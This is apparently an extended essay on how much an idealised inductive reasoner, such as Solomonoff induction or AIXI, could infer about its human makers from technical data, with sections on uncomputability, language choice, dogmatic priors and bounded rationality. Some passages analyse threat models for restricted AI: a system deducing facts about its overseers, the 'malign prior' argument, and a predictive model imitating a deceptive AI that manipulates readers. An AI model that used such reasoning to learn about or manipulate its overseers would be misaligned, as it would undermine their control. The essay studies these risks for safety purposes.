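titotal's strongest evidence on this point was a trick. The post begins with two images, an apple and some grass, and invites readers to think how a superintelligence might deduce general relativity from them. Near the end, titotal reveals that both images were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An inducer that explained the images with general relativity would have been wrong about the process that drew them.

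Defenders of the claim had two answers. First, a photograph contains traces of physics that a drawing may lack, such as the way a lens bends different colours by different amounts. Second, even a drawing has a history, since the artist had seen real apples and lived under real physical laws. If the picture is detailed enough, its shortest complete explanation might be a universe that contains artists, plus the location of this artist within it. I think the second answer is the best defence of the argument, although it means the ideal inducer would learn physics by inferring what sort of world would produce such a file, more than from the apple itself.

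Several readers also complained that titotal had imagined a clever physicist when the right model was something like AIXI, which would consider a vast number of hypotheses at once and use every regularity in the pixels. That is a reasonable way to find an upper limit, and one defender took the apple claim to be about a theoretical ideal. But people go wrong when they apply this limit to a real machine. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes between the most anyone could infer from some data and what a reasoner could infer with a realistic amount of work. The computer scientist grants that three images might contain enough information to discover gravity, but does not believe that any superintelligence would discover it from them.

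The reply in Yudkowsky's dialogue is that anyone who says a real agent could not extract some information in the data is making a claim about which shortcuts to Solomonoff induction exist. That is correct, but anyone who says a real agent would extract it is also making such a claim, and Solomonoff induction itself doesn't settle who is right.

### From laws to people

An ideal inducer that had found the correct laws of physics would still need much more information to know about people. The dialogue itself illustrates this with a library that contains every possible book. A very short program can print the whole library, but picking out one particular book takes about as many bits as the book contains. Similarly, if the digits of π behave as mathematicians expect, they contain *Hamlet* somewhere, but the number giving its starting position is about as long as the play.

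Earth is a particular book in this sense. The same laws allow planets with other creatures or with none, and Earth's history includes an enormous number of accidents. The dialogue puts human DNA at 750 megabytes and gives a guess of 7.5 to 75 megabytes for the instructions that might be enough to wire up a brain. In the discussion under *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, one reader allowed up to 10 gigabytes for a complete description of a newborn baby. Even the lowest of these figures is thousands of times larger than a few kilobytes of physical law, and it doesn't include language, customs or history.

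Shorter descriptions of the genome may exist, since evolution produced it and evolution follows from the laws of physics. But evolution also depended on chance mutations and on which animals happened to survive, and a program that reproduced the genome would need to specify those accidents or some regularity behind them.

Yudkowsky answers that the inducer could simulate every simple universe, look for the places where somebody would compile exactly the data it had received, and treat those places as candidates for its own location. It would therefore not have to guess the details blindly. According to the dialogue, the method would work as long as there was any correlation at all to use.

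The argument is right in principle, and part of the inference requires little data. An inducer that knew the laws of physics could work out what sort of creature tends to write physics exercises. Such creatures presumably evolved, need energy, and cooperate well enough to do science. They probably also make mistakes and sometimes disagree. Even this much knowledge would be a problem for a designer who wanted the system to know nothing about its makers. But these conclusions describe a typical maker and would be the same whether or not the actual makers were human.

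To learn what distinguishes humans from the other candidates, the inducer needs data that would have been different if its makers had been different. Imagine two worlds, A and B, with the same physics. The inhabitants of A are competitive and care a great deal about status, and the inhabitants of B are not and do not. Both would compile the same file of exercises with the same probability, say 2^(−1,000). Bayes' rule gives

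posterior odds = prior odds × 2^(−1,000) / 2^(−1,000) = prior odds

If the program for A is three bits shorter than the program for B, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of A both before and after the file arrives. If the two worlds also agree about every later file, the odds will stay the same even after a trillion exercises. The inducer will assign 89% probability to its makers caring about status. None of that confidence comes from the data, but the number alone doesn't show this. With a different programming language, the odds might be 8 to 1 in favour of B.

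### The limit set by mutual information

Two kinds of maker will rarely produce exactly the same data with exactly the same probability, so a more useful question is how much the data depend on the makers. Information theory has a measure for this. If H is the thing to be inferred and D is the data, their mutual information is

I(H; D) = uncertainty about H before seeing D − average uncertainty about H afterwards

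with both uncertainties in bits. It is zero when H and D are independent, and it can never exceed the uncertainty that was there at the start.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the inducer has narrowed its makers down to 2^30 equally likely kinds, or about a billion, which leaves 30 bits of uncertainty. Suppose also that the only trait of the makers that affects the exercises is which round numbers they like, as with the multiples of ten earlier, and that the kinds divide evenly among 16 number bases. A long enough file will reveal the base, which removes four bits of uncertainty. The other 26 bits remain, so about 67 million kinds of maker are still equally likely, and more exercises of the same sort will not reduce that number.

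More intelligence will not reduce it either. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that no calculation on D can yield more information about H than D contains. A more intelligent reasoner may get closer to the four bits but cannot exceed them.

The limit is an average, so an unusual file might reveal more. It also depends on the prior, because the inducer measures its uncertainty over the worlds it considers possible. *That Alien Message* concedes nearly the same point when it says that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. For a restricted system, the practical question is whether technical data are nearly uncorrelated with the facts the designer wants to hide.

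### What technical data could reveal

Readers of *That Alien Message* argued about this in 2008. One doubted that an AI could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since the video was just as likely to come from another species. Another listed what the video might reveal, including the strength of the planet's gravity, the density of its air and the construction of the camera. The camera records red, green and blue, which suggests that its makers see rather than navigate by sonar, and that they see in three colours. The first reader accepted that much of this could narrow the possibilities, but thought it still left a very wide range of possible minds and so gave little guidance on how to manipulate any of them.

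I think the sceptic had the better of that exchange as far as one video is concerned. A large technical library is another matter. Physics exercises use 9.8 metres per second squared for gravity and about 100,000 pascals for air pressure, so they give away the surface conditions of one planet. They divide the day into 86,400 seconds. They deal with cannonballs, lifts and cars much more often than a random choice of mechanical problems would. Engineering files are worse from the designer's point of view. The drawings for a staircase, a pair of scissors and a keyboard depend heavily on the bodies of the people who will use them, and the drawings for a lock depend on the fact that some people steal. (A system that could read its own code would have another source of evidence.)

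A test with human decoders illustrates the difference between facts a message contains and facts it leaves out. In 2016 the astrophysicist René Heller published a pretend message from aliens, about two million bits long, with a set of questions about the senders. The Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016) posted the answers, which included a typical height of 2.45 metres and a lifespan of 180 years. Nobody could have derived those figures from the laws of physics, but Heller had put them in the message. He also asked what kind of object the senders lived on, and did not know the answer himself. The picture in the message was consistent with both a planet around a small star and a moon of a giant planet.

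The other test was an art project in which a European spacecraft at Mars transmitted a simulated alien message. According to ESA, Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter, ran simulations for days before they found that it was an image of five amino acids. They shared a planet, a biology and a culture with the artist who wrote the message, but recovering its structure did not settle its meaning. Gizmodo reported that people were still debating what it meant.

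The size of the library matters so much because small amounts of information can add up. If each exercise provided a thousandth of a bit about its authors, ten million exercises could provide up to 10,000 bits, but they would reach that total only if different exercises bore on different facts. Ten million hints that people count in tens provide no more than the few bits needed to specify the number ten. Even 10,000 bits is only about 1,250 bytes, tiny compared with the 7.5 megabytes at the low end of the dialogue's range for a brain. But an ideal inducer with a good prior over possible creatures could learn a lot from 10,000 bits about which creatures had made the library.

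## Where the ideal breaks down: uncomputability, choice of language, and reasoning about itself

Having a good prior over possible creatures is a strong assumption. Solomonoff's theory gives a different prior for each programming language, and no computer can calculate exact predictions from any of them. In addition, none of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. These problems are in the theory itself and are separate from a real machine's limited computing resources.

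### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that Rudolf Carnap's search for a formal logic of induction could not succeed. Sterkenburg restates Putnam's argument as a conflict between two demands on a predictor. The predictor should eventually learn every pattern a program can produce, and a computer should be able to run it.

For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a computable sequence that it fails to learn. A program can build this sequence one bit at a time by running the predictor on the sequence so far and adding the bit to which it gives the lower probability, or 0 if both have a probability of one half. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

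One simple predictor works by counting. It calculates the probability that the next bit is 1 by adding one to the number of 1s so far and dividing by two more than the number of bits so far. The sequence built against it has a 1 wherever this probability is below one half, and a 0 otherwise. The probability starts at one half, so the first bit is 0. It then falls to 1/3, so the second bit is 1, which brings it back to one half and makes the third bit 0. The result is the simple alternating pattern 010101…, yet the predictor never does better on it than a coin. A more sophisticated predictor could detect the alternation, but the same procedure would then produce a different sequence that it also fails to predict.

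Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, but it does not show that any particular computable predictor would fail to learn about people. The program that defeats a predictor contains a copy of that predictor and a few lines of code to reverse its guesses, and physics exercises are not produced by such programs.

Solomonoff's predictor escapes the trap only because no program can run it.

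### Answers that converge without warning

No program can calculate M(x) exactly, but one can approximate it from below. It runs all possible programs in rotation, a few steps at a time, and adds a program's weight to a running total when that program prints something that begins with x. The total never falls, and it eventually gets arbitrarily close to M(x). But some programs that have printed nothing so far will eventually print x, others never will, and no general method can distinguish them.

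Predictions are harder to approximate than the total M(x), because a prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts keep rising as more programs are found. Suppose the programs found so far have 10 units of weight, and 8 of those units belong to programs that print a 1 after x. The estimated probability of a 1 is 0.8. A billion steps later, a short but very slow program prints x followed by a 0 and adds 30 units, which lowers the estimate to 0.2.

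A quantity like this is limit-computable, meaning that some program's successive answers converge to it, but there is no way to know how close they are. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which its user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. They argue that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research, because an ordinary computer cannot approach anything harder to compute.

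Solomonoff's predictor is limit-computable, but a seemingly minor change to its prior can remove that property. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) ranks several versions of the prior by how far they are from computable. One version leaves out every program that at some point stops printing, and its predictions are not limit-computable.

AIXI fails the standard for two reasons. First, if two actions have exactly the same expected reward, a program that always picks the one with the higher current estimate may switch between them forever, because the estimates keep changing. Second, when the horizon is infinite, AIXI's original definition counts only futures in which the observations never stop, and it is harder to determine whether a program will keep printing forever than whether it will print one more bit.

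Leike and Hutter repair both faults. They accept any action whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best, so that a program no longer has to settle exact ties, and they calculate expected reward one step at a time instead of requiring the agent to survive forever. The resulting agent is limit-computable but still not computable. AIXI is uncomputable because it uses a mixture over all programs; an agent that already knew its environment's true probabilities could compute near-optimal actions.

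Defenders of the ideal find this encouraging. Solomonoff said in 1997 that the theory could be a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate, even though nobody could compute it. But anyone who uses an approximation has to decide when to stop the program and act on its answer. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule makes this decision, the rule and the program together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule can make the decision, the ideal remains just as unattainable.

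Relaxing the demand for computability to accept any limit-computable predictor does not help either. A stronger version of the diagonal argument shows that no limit-computable predictor can do as well as every other, and the same holds at each higher level of uncomputability. Sterkenburg concludes that no predictor meets both of Putnam's demands and that Solomonoff's is not "nearly" universal in any useful sense. This is a little harsh on the mathematics, since the error bound still holds for the ideal predictor, but it is a fair answer to anyone who hopes that a growing system will inherit the bound. No computable formula can give a waiting time after which the approximate predictions are reliable, because such a formula would make the predictor computable.

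### The choice of language

Everyone who uses the theory also has to choose a programming language. The standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

This generalizes the earlier point about Lisp and Python, with c as the length of the longer of the two interpreters. The corresponding priors also dominate each other, so changing the language adds only a fixed amount to the bound on total log loss, no matter how long the data is.

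A fixed difference in program length can still determine which hypothesis is favored when the data are short. Suppose an inducer has seen ten 0s in a row and is considering two hypotheses, that the sequence is all 0s or that it is ten 0s followed by endless 1s. In language A, the program for all 0s takes 5 bits and the other takes 15. Language B has a built-in instruction for switching after ten places, so the lengths are reversed.

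| | All 0s | Ten 0s, then 1s | Odds after ten 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 5 bits | 15 bits | 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is 0 |
| Language B | 15 bits | 5 bits | 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is 1 |

Both programs fit the data perfectly, so the data don't correct either inducer. If the eleventh bit is 0, the user of language B drops the switching hypothesis. Other strange hypotheses may take its place, but if the sequence really is all 0s, dominance limits the inducer to 15 wrong predictions in total. This limit is of little help to someone with only ten bits of data.

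Sterkenburg describes the same weakness in more general terms. The difference in complexity per bit between two fixed languages shrinks to zero as the data grow, but for any fixed data, the difference can be arbitrarily large depending on which languages are chosen.

For a restricted system, the choice of language matters most for inferring facts about people. Suppose the interpreters between two languages each take 50,000 bits, or about six kilobytes. Changing the language could then shift the odds between two hypotheses by up to 100,000 bits. If each frame of video adds 0.01 bits of evidence for a law of physics, ten million frames would make up the difference, and a camera records that many in under two days. The technical library in the earlier example provided at most 10,000 bits about its authors. It might contain enough evidence to settle the physics in either language, but the system's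 conclusion about who wrote the exercises could still depend on the choice of language.

This is the worst case. Two sensible languages might give very similar lengths to descriptions of possible creatures, and then the 10,000 bits would matter a great deal. But the invariance theorem does not guarantee that, since a language with one tentacled species built in would be just as universal as any other. Choosing a sensible language for describing creatures is no easier than choosing a sensible prior over them.

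### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Neth, whose argument Sterkenburg reports, argues that two defenses of the ideal do not work together. Defenders respond to the objection that nobody can compute the ideal by recommending a computable approximation, and to the objection that the prior depends on the language by saying that the differences disappear with enough data.

The effect of the choice of language fades with more data because every version of Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable pattern. A computable approximation cannot do this, because Putnam's construction always yields a computable sequence that it never learns. A different approximation may learn that sequence, so two people could run different approximations on the same endless data and disagree forever. A defender of Solomonoff induction must therefore give up either computability or the guarantee that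 the choice of language will eventually stop mattering.

One way to avoid this problem is to allow only approximations that give some probability to the same patterns. Their predictions would then agree in the long run wherever one of those patterns is true. Scientists do something like this when they share a set of models, and it works well enough. But it gives up the claim that induction needs no assumptions except that the world is computable. The designers of a restricted system would supply the shared assumptions, and what the system could infer about people would partly depend on those assumptions.

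### Priors that never let go

An agent that acts has a worse problem with language than a predictor does, because its choices determine which of its mistakes it gets to discover. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows how badly this can go. Pick any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. Now imagine an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever if the agent once departs from it. The paper calls this outcome hell. Mix the two together with nearly all the weight on the second environment:

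ξ′ = ½ × (hell for disobedience) + ε/2 × (the usual mixture)

The result is still a universal prior, since every environment keeps a positive weight. With ε = 0.01, the threat of hell has about 99% of the total weight. While the agent obeys, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence reduces that figure. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and disobedience brings a reward only if the threat is false, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep doing nothing as long as it expects that to bring a reward of more than 0.01.

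The paper calls this a dogmatic prior. In one of its examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but a dogmatic prior holds it to a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the construction to collections of environments that do not include the mixture itself.

Another construction makes every action look equally good. The new language begins each program with m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions before the environment receives them. Since all the scramblings are equally likely, the agent expects the same results whatever it does in those m steps. If it cares only about those steps, it has no reason to prefer one policy to another.

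These results also undermine the Legg–Hutter score. An agent that is AIXI in one language can score close to the minimum in another, and in a suitable language an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

The paper acknowledges that such languages are unnatural, and perhaps nobody would choose them, but they are hard to exclude on principle. Requiring short interpreters to and from some ordinary language would not reliably exclude them. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic language can run the ordinary language's programs with at most 7 extra bits, and the interpreter in the other direction is also short if the policy and the ordinary language are simple. Somebody would also have to choose the ordinary language. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by ranking languages according to how easily they simulate one another, but he found that no stable ranking exists.

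The agent can also be made to explore more. *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives a limit-computable agent whose performance, averaged over time, approaches the best it can still achieve in every computable environment. An agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap where its actions make no difference, because it can then do no better. Agents of this kind also take exploratory actions that they expect to lose them a lot of reward.

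Dogmatic priors do not affect a system that only predicts a fixed file, but they would affect a restricted system once it began to act. A belief its experience had never tested could determine whether it ever ran the experiment that revealed something about its makers.

### A reasoner outside its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities some program can approach from below. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than these probabilities, so none of these environments contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that when two AIXI agents interact, each is part of the other's environment, but neither has a hypothesis that is true of the other. The theorem that AIXI's predictions approach the truth therefore does not apply, because it requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses, a condition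 known as having a "grain of truth".

AIXI's definition also separates the agent from the world. Its hypotheses treat actions as inputs to the environment and don't explain where they come from. If a computer in a laboratory could somehow run AIXI, AIXI could learn from its camera that the room contained a computer, and even that the computer's outputs always matched its own actions. But it could not arrive at a complete and correct theory in which that computer was calculating those actions.

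Critics argue that AIXI might carelessly destroy its own hardware because it has no concept of its own death. Defenders reply that it doesn't need one, because it can model its destruction as a blank screen and no further reward, which is a computable possibility, and learn to avoid whatever seems likely to lead to it. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, since AIXI would need warnings that didn't kill it.

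AIXI can still infer things about its makers despite these limits. If it can read a file that contains its own source code, it can treat the file as ordinary data and use the comments, variable names and units as evidence about whoever wrote it. A keyboard or circuit board seen through a camera is also evidence, and AIXI can conclude that creatures with fingers probably built the machine it sees. Over any finite period, it can even treat that machine as running some computable program, because a long enough table of stored answers would reproduce everything AIXI does in that period. But it cannot take the step from "somebody built that machine, which works like this" to "somebody built me, so my own way of reasoning is evidence about them".

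Several researchers have tried to supply that step. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns to predict its own actions as well as its observations, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter proposed in 2025, predicts actions and observations together as a single sequence. This agent is still too hard to compute to be one of its own hypotheses, so it fails on some sequences.

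Meulemans and colleagues go further by taking whole universes as hypotheses, each a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. To let those universes contain agents like the one doing the reasoning, they give every program access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could. A program can use the oracle to check whether the ideal predictor would give the next bit a probability greater than some number p. But the ideal predictor is a mixture of all these programs, and their behaviour depends on the oracle's answers. Because this is circular, it was not obvious that any set of answers would be consistent. Their main technical result is that a consistent set exists.

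This repair requires all agents that use the oracle to share one prior. They can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. An older device, the reflective oracle, avoids both restrictions, but it can assign arbitrary probabilities to the output of programs that never finish. Neither device makes the agent computable or removes dogmatic beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any fixed set of deterministic policies, however foolish, there are beliefs that make those policies look best to the agents and that their experience never contradicts.

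The repaired agent can treat its own choices as evidence about what other agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent will betray if it regards its opponent as a separate part of the environment, but if it knows the opponent is an exact copy of itself, it can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and cooperate. The prior supports this reasoning because it gives more weight to universes with shorter programs, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents.

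By the same logic, an inducer that understands that it was built can learn about its builders by examining how it thinks, if they left traces of their own habits in its design. Removing every mention of people from the training data would not remove this source of evidence. An ordinary trained network could in principle use it too. A network is computable, so the theorem that excludes AIXI from its own hypotheses does not apply to it, although it has too little memory to simulate itself in full.

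### Inhabitants who write the predictions

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, both AI alignment researchers, have argued that the universal prior is "malign". They mean that it gives weight to worlds whose inhabitants are deliberately trying to influence its predictions. The argument has the following premises:

1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves and acquires enormous computing power. The prior ignores running time, so it does not penalise the billions of simulated years this takes.
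2. Some of these inhabitants would want to influence other universes, and might realise that reasoners elsewhere were making decisions with the universal prior.
3. A program can run such a universe and print whatever appears at a particular place in it. Inhabitants who worked out which places had short descriptions could write there, and so control what the program predicted.
4. They would write accurate predictions until an important decision depended on the next one, and then write whatever served their aims.
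5. Together, these programs have enough weight to compete with the honest explanation of the data.

Much depends on the last premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest program needs 5,000 bits for the laws of physics and 400 bits to pick out the camera that recorded the data. A malign program also needs 5,000 bits for its laws, but only 50 to specify the place where its inhabitants write, since they chose one that was easy to describe. They must also decide whose data to imitate, and dividing their efforts among 2^250 possible targets adds another 250 bits. The honest program takes 5,400 bits and the malign one 5,300, so the malign one gets 2^100 times the weight. With 2^400 targets, the honest program would get 2^50 times the weight of the malign one. Nobody knows the real figures, and they would depend on the language.

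One objection comes from dominance. If the true explanation takes 5,400 bits and fully determines the data, the ideal inducer can make at most 5,400 wrong predictions in total, and each deliberate error eliminates the programs that made it. This does not defeat Christiano and Xu's argument, because one badly timed error might be enough. Many civilisations with conflicting aims might also write different things and partly cancel each other out. The second premise is awkward too, because nobody can run Solomonoff induction, yet the inhabitants would have to expect somebody to use it, or a close enough approximation, for decisions worth influencing.

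If the argument is sound, withholding data about people from an ideal inducer would not eliminate hypotheses that contain scheming minds. These hypotheses have positive weight before any data arrive, and data about physics would favour those whose inhabitants imitated physics well.

A bounded inducer cannot run a universe for billions of years to see what somebody writes there, and even a modest penalty on running time would remove most of the malign programs' advantage. Training a neural network does not involve searching through universes either. But there is a related danger with a predictor that has learned about powerful AI systems from its data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of asking such a model to predict a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated a year from now. The model might predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI writing to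 manipulate its readers, and then output its best guess at that text. Even an imperfect guess could be dangerous. This danger depends on what the model has learned about its own world, so removing information about people and AI systems from the training data might reduce it, though that would not affect the malign programs in the universal prior.

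## Bounded rationality: what good reasoning means when thinking is costly

Any reasoner that someone could build needs time, memory and energy to think. Solomonoff's theory doesn't account for this, and neither does standard decision theory, in which an agent should take the action with the highest expected reward, however long it takes to find. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed other standards for reasoners with limited resources, and under some of these standards, the best behaviour is very different from the ideal.

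### From good enough to the best program

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued in the 1950s that people with limited time satisfice, meaning they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it instead of searching for the best one. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000. Satisficing describes a lot of real behaviour, but it leaves open why the level should be £300,000 and not £320,000.

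In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II chess player with a time limit examines whichever positions lead it to the best move it could have found in that time. But working out which positions to examine may take longer than the game. Deciding how long to spend working that out also takes time, and so on without end.

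*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) avoids the regress by optimising the program instead of the single decision. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but might take 10^50 times too long and lose on the clock. On a computer with eight megabytes of program memory, only a finite number of programs fit, and at least one of them has the best expected score against a given set of opponents under tournament rules. That program is bounded-optimal for that machine, and the machine can run it by definition. Finding the program is a separate problem, which the paper does not solve for chess.

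"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" solves simpler cases, such as a machine that reads addresses and sorts mail. The machine has a set of procedures, each with a known running time and a known average quality. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount c, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality minus c times running time. An uncertain deadline can also favor a faster procedure over a higher-quality one. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The highest-quality procedure, run alone, has an expected value of only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because the deadline usually comes before it finishes. The 5-second procedure has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

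Cognitive scientists have applied the same idea to people. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, a researcher describes the problem a mind has to solve, lists the operations available to it and the time and effort each takes, works out the best strategy, and compares it with what people do. For example, people's numerical estimates tend to stay too close to the number they started from. This is a mistake by the standard of exact Bayesian inference, but if each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before, stopping early can be the best strategy.

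### A thousand hypotheses

The best bounded reasoner is not always a Bayesian who stops early, as an invented example shows.

A computer has to decide whether to keep a faulty pump running. It has 1,000 hypotheses about the fault, and exactly one is true. Ten of them are dangerous faults with a prior probability of 0.05% each. The other 990 are harmless and share the remaining 99.5%, or about 0.1% each. Running the pump earns 100 points if the fault is harmless and loses 10,000 if it is dangerous. Shutting it down earns nothing. Checking whether one hypothesis is true loses 1 point.

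| Policy | Expected reward | Cost of checking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing and run the pump | 49.5 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Check all 1,000, then decide | 99.5 | 1,000 | −900.5 |
| Check the ten most probable, then decide | 49.5 | 10 | 39.5 |
| Check the ten dangerous ones, then decide | 99.5 | 10 | 89.5 |

Exact updating loses many points. Checking the most probable hypotheses first and stopping when the budget runs out is worse than not thinking at all, because confirming a harmless fault never changes the decision. The best policy checks the ten dangerous faults, which are the least probable, and runs the pump if it finds none of them, usually without identifying the actual fault. Stopping as soon as it finds a dangerous fault saves a small fraction of a point.

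Working out which ten hypotheses matter may take a lot of Bayesian calculation. But a designer or a training process can do this calculation once, and the finished program then needs only the resulting list.

A restricted system that earns its reward by solving physics exercises is in a similar position. Most hypotheses about who wrote the exercises are like the harmless faults, since they change none of the answers. An ideal inducer would still update its probabilities for them, because it has unlimited computation. A bounded-optimal program would ignore them unless a fact about the authors, such as a taste for round numbers, improved its answers enough to justify the computation needed to learn it.

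### A price for each bit

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, put the trade-off into a single formula. They took it from physics, where pushing a molecule into a smaller part of its box takes work in proportion to the number of bits this fixes about the molecule's position. With the cost in bits, a reasoner chooses the probabilities p that maximise

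Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / p₀(x)]

Here x is an option and U(x) is the gain from choosing it. The reasoner would choose x with probability p₀(x) if it didn't think at all, and chooses it with probability p(x) after thinking. The first sum is therefore the expected gain. The second is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and measures how far thinking has shifted the choice. The number β sets the exchange rate, so that each bit of shift costs 1/β points. The whole expression has the form of what physicists call free energy, with the sign reversed, and the best choice is

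p(x) = p₀(x) × 2^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose one of eight doors hides a prize worth 3 points, and a reasoner who doesn't think picks a door at random, earning 0.375 points on average. Finding the right door with certainty takes three bits. If each bit deducts 1 point (β = 1), certainty leaves no net gain. Under the formula, it is best to think just enough to pick the right door 53% of the time, for a net gain of about 0.91 points. If each bit deducts half a point (β = 2), that probability rises to 90%. The reasoner becomes perfectly rational as β grows without limit, and chooses without thinking when β = 0.

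Ortega and Braun also show that β behaves much like the number of options a reasoner samples before choosing the best. In their example, the reasoner draws numbered balls from an urn, and each draw reduces the payoff by 0.02. Each further draw raises the expected maximum by less, so it is best to stop after about 35. This justifies satisficing without a regress, provided that the reasoner draws until its resources run out and leaves the analysis to an observer.

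*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes the cost term as a generic stand-in for processing costs, which can also represent a channel's limited capacity. For the present question, the term has a serious gap because it ignores how much computation it takes to obtain a bit of information. Someone who thinks it equally likely that White can or cannot force a win at chess needs one bit to settle the matter, and the formula gives that bit the same cost as one learned by looking at a tossed coin. Ortega and Braun leave the connection with running time and memory to future work, but those are the costs that matter most to a reasoner trying to get from the laws of physics to people.

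### Knowing every consequence

Standard Bayesian theory assumes logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. This assumption follows from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

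A person can be as unsure about an uncalculated digit of π as about a coin hidden under a cup, even though they could work out the digit without observing anything. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe a choice between 0.6 points for certain and a number of points equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. The sensible choice for anyone who can't predict the digit is the 0.6 points, but Bayesian decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit and then choosing.

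Much of the reasoning from physics to people is calculation, like finding a digit of π. Given the correct laws of nature and an accurate description of the early Earth, a system with enough computing power could mostly calculate whether large molecules can copy themselves, whether the copies tend to develop eyes, and whether animals that live in groups tend to deceive one another. It would need more data to learn how chance events turned out. Yudkowsky's method of simulating every simple universe consists almost entirely of such calculation. An ideal inducer has no limit on computation, so it can do all of this. A bounded inducer could know the laws perfectly and still not have worked out whether eyes or deceit tend to develop, and some of the consequences may be infeasible for any machine to compute.

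### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to define good guesses about consequences that a reasoner has not yet worked out. Their answer, logical induction, treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Traders buy and sell these shares while a theorem prover slowly publishes proofs. Each trader is a computer program that reads the prices and places orders every day, and its daily running time may grow no faster than some polynomial in the number of days.

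A trader exploits the market if its possible profits are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the statement was proved. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader of this kind can exploit.

A market that paid out only on proofs would give the probability that a sentence is provable rather than true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. Logical induction values a trader's shares in every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the published theorems under the basic rules of logic. A trader can then profit whenever the prices of a sentence and its negation don't add up to a dollar, even if nobody ever proves either one and the trader doesn't know what the sentence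 is about.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that each day pools a growing number of traders, limits each one's losses, and searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change. They exist even for a sentence stating that its own price today is below 50 cents. Its price settles so close to 50 cents that no trader can detect which side it is on.

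The inductor's prices are guaranteed to converge, and the final prices are consistent with one another. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the inductor learns to give each one a high price on the day it comes up, often long before a proof appears. In the limit, its beliefs dominate Solomonoff's predictor in the same sense that Solomonoff's predictor dominates every computable one.

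The inductor may take any number of days to learn a pattern, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give the waiting time for every theorem. Suppose such a formula gave the day after which the price of any provable sentence stays within a chosen margin of $1. To find out whether a sentence is provable, one could search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin that its price misses after the stated day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. The formula would therefore make it possible to decide provability for every sentence, which is impossible.

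The algorithm also has an "abysmal runtime", and nobody can direct it to focus on one question. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs.
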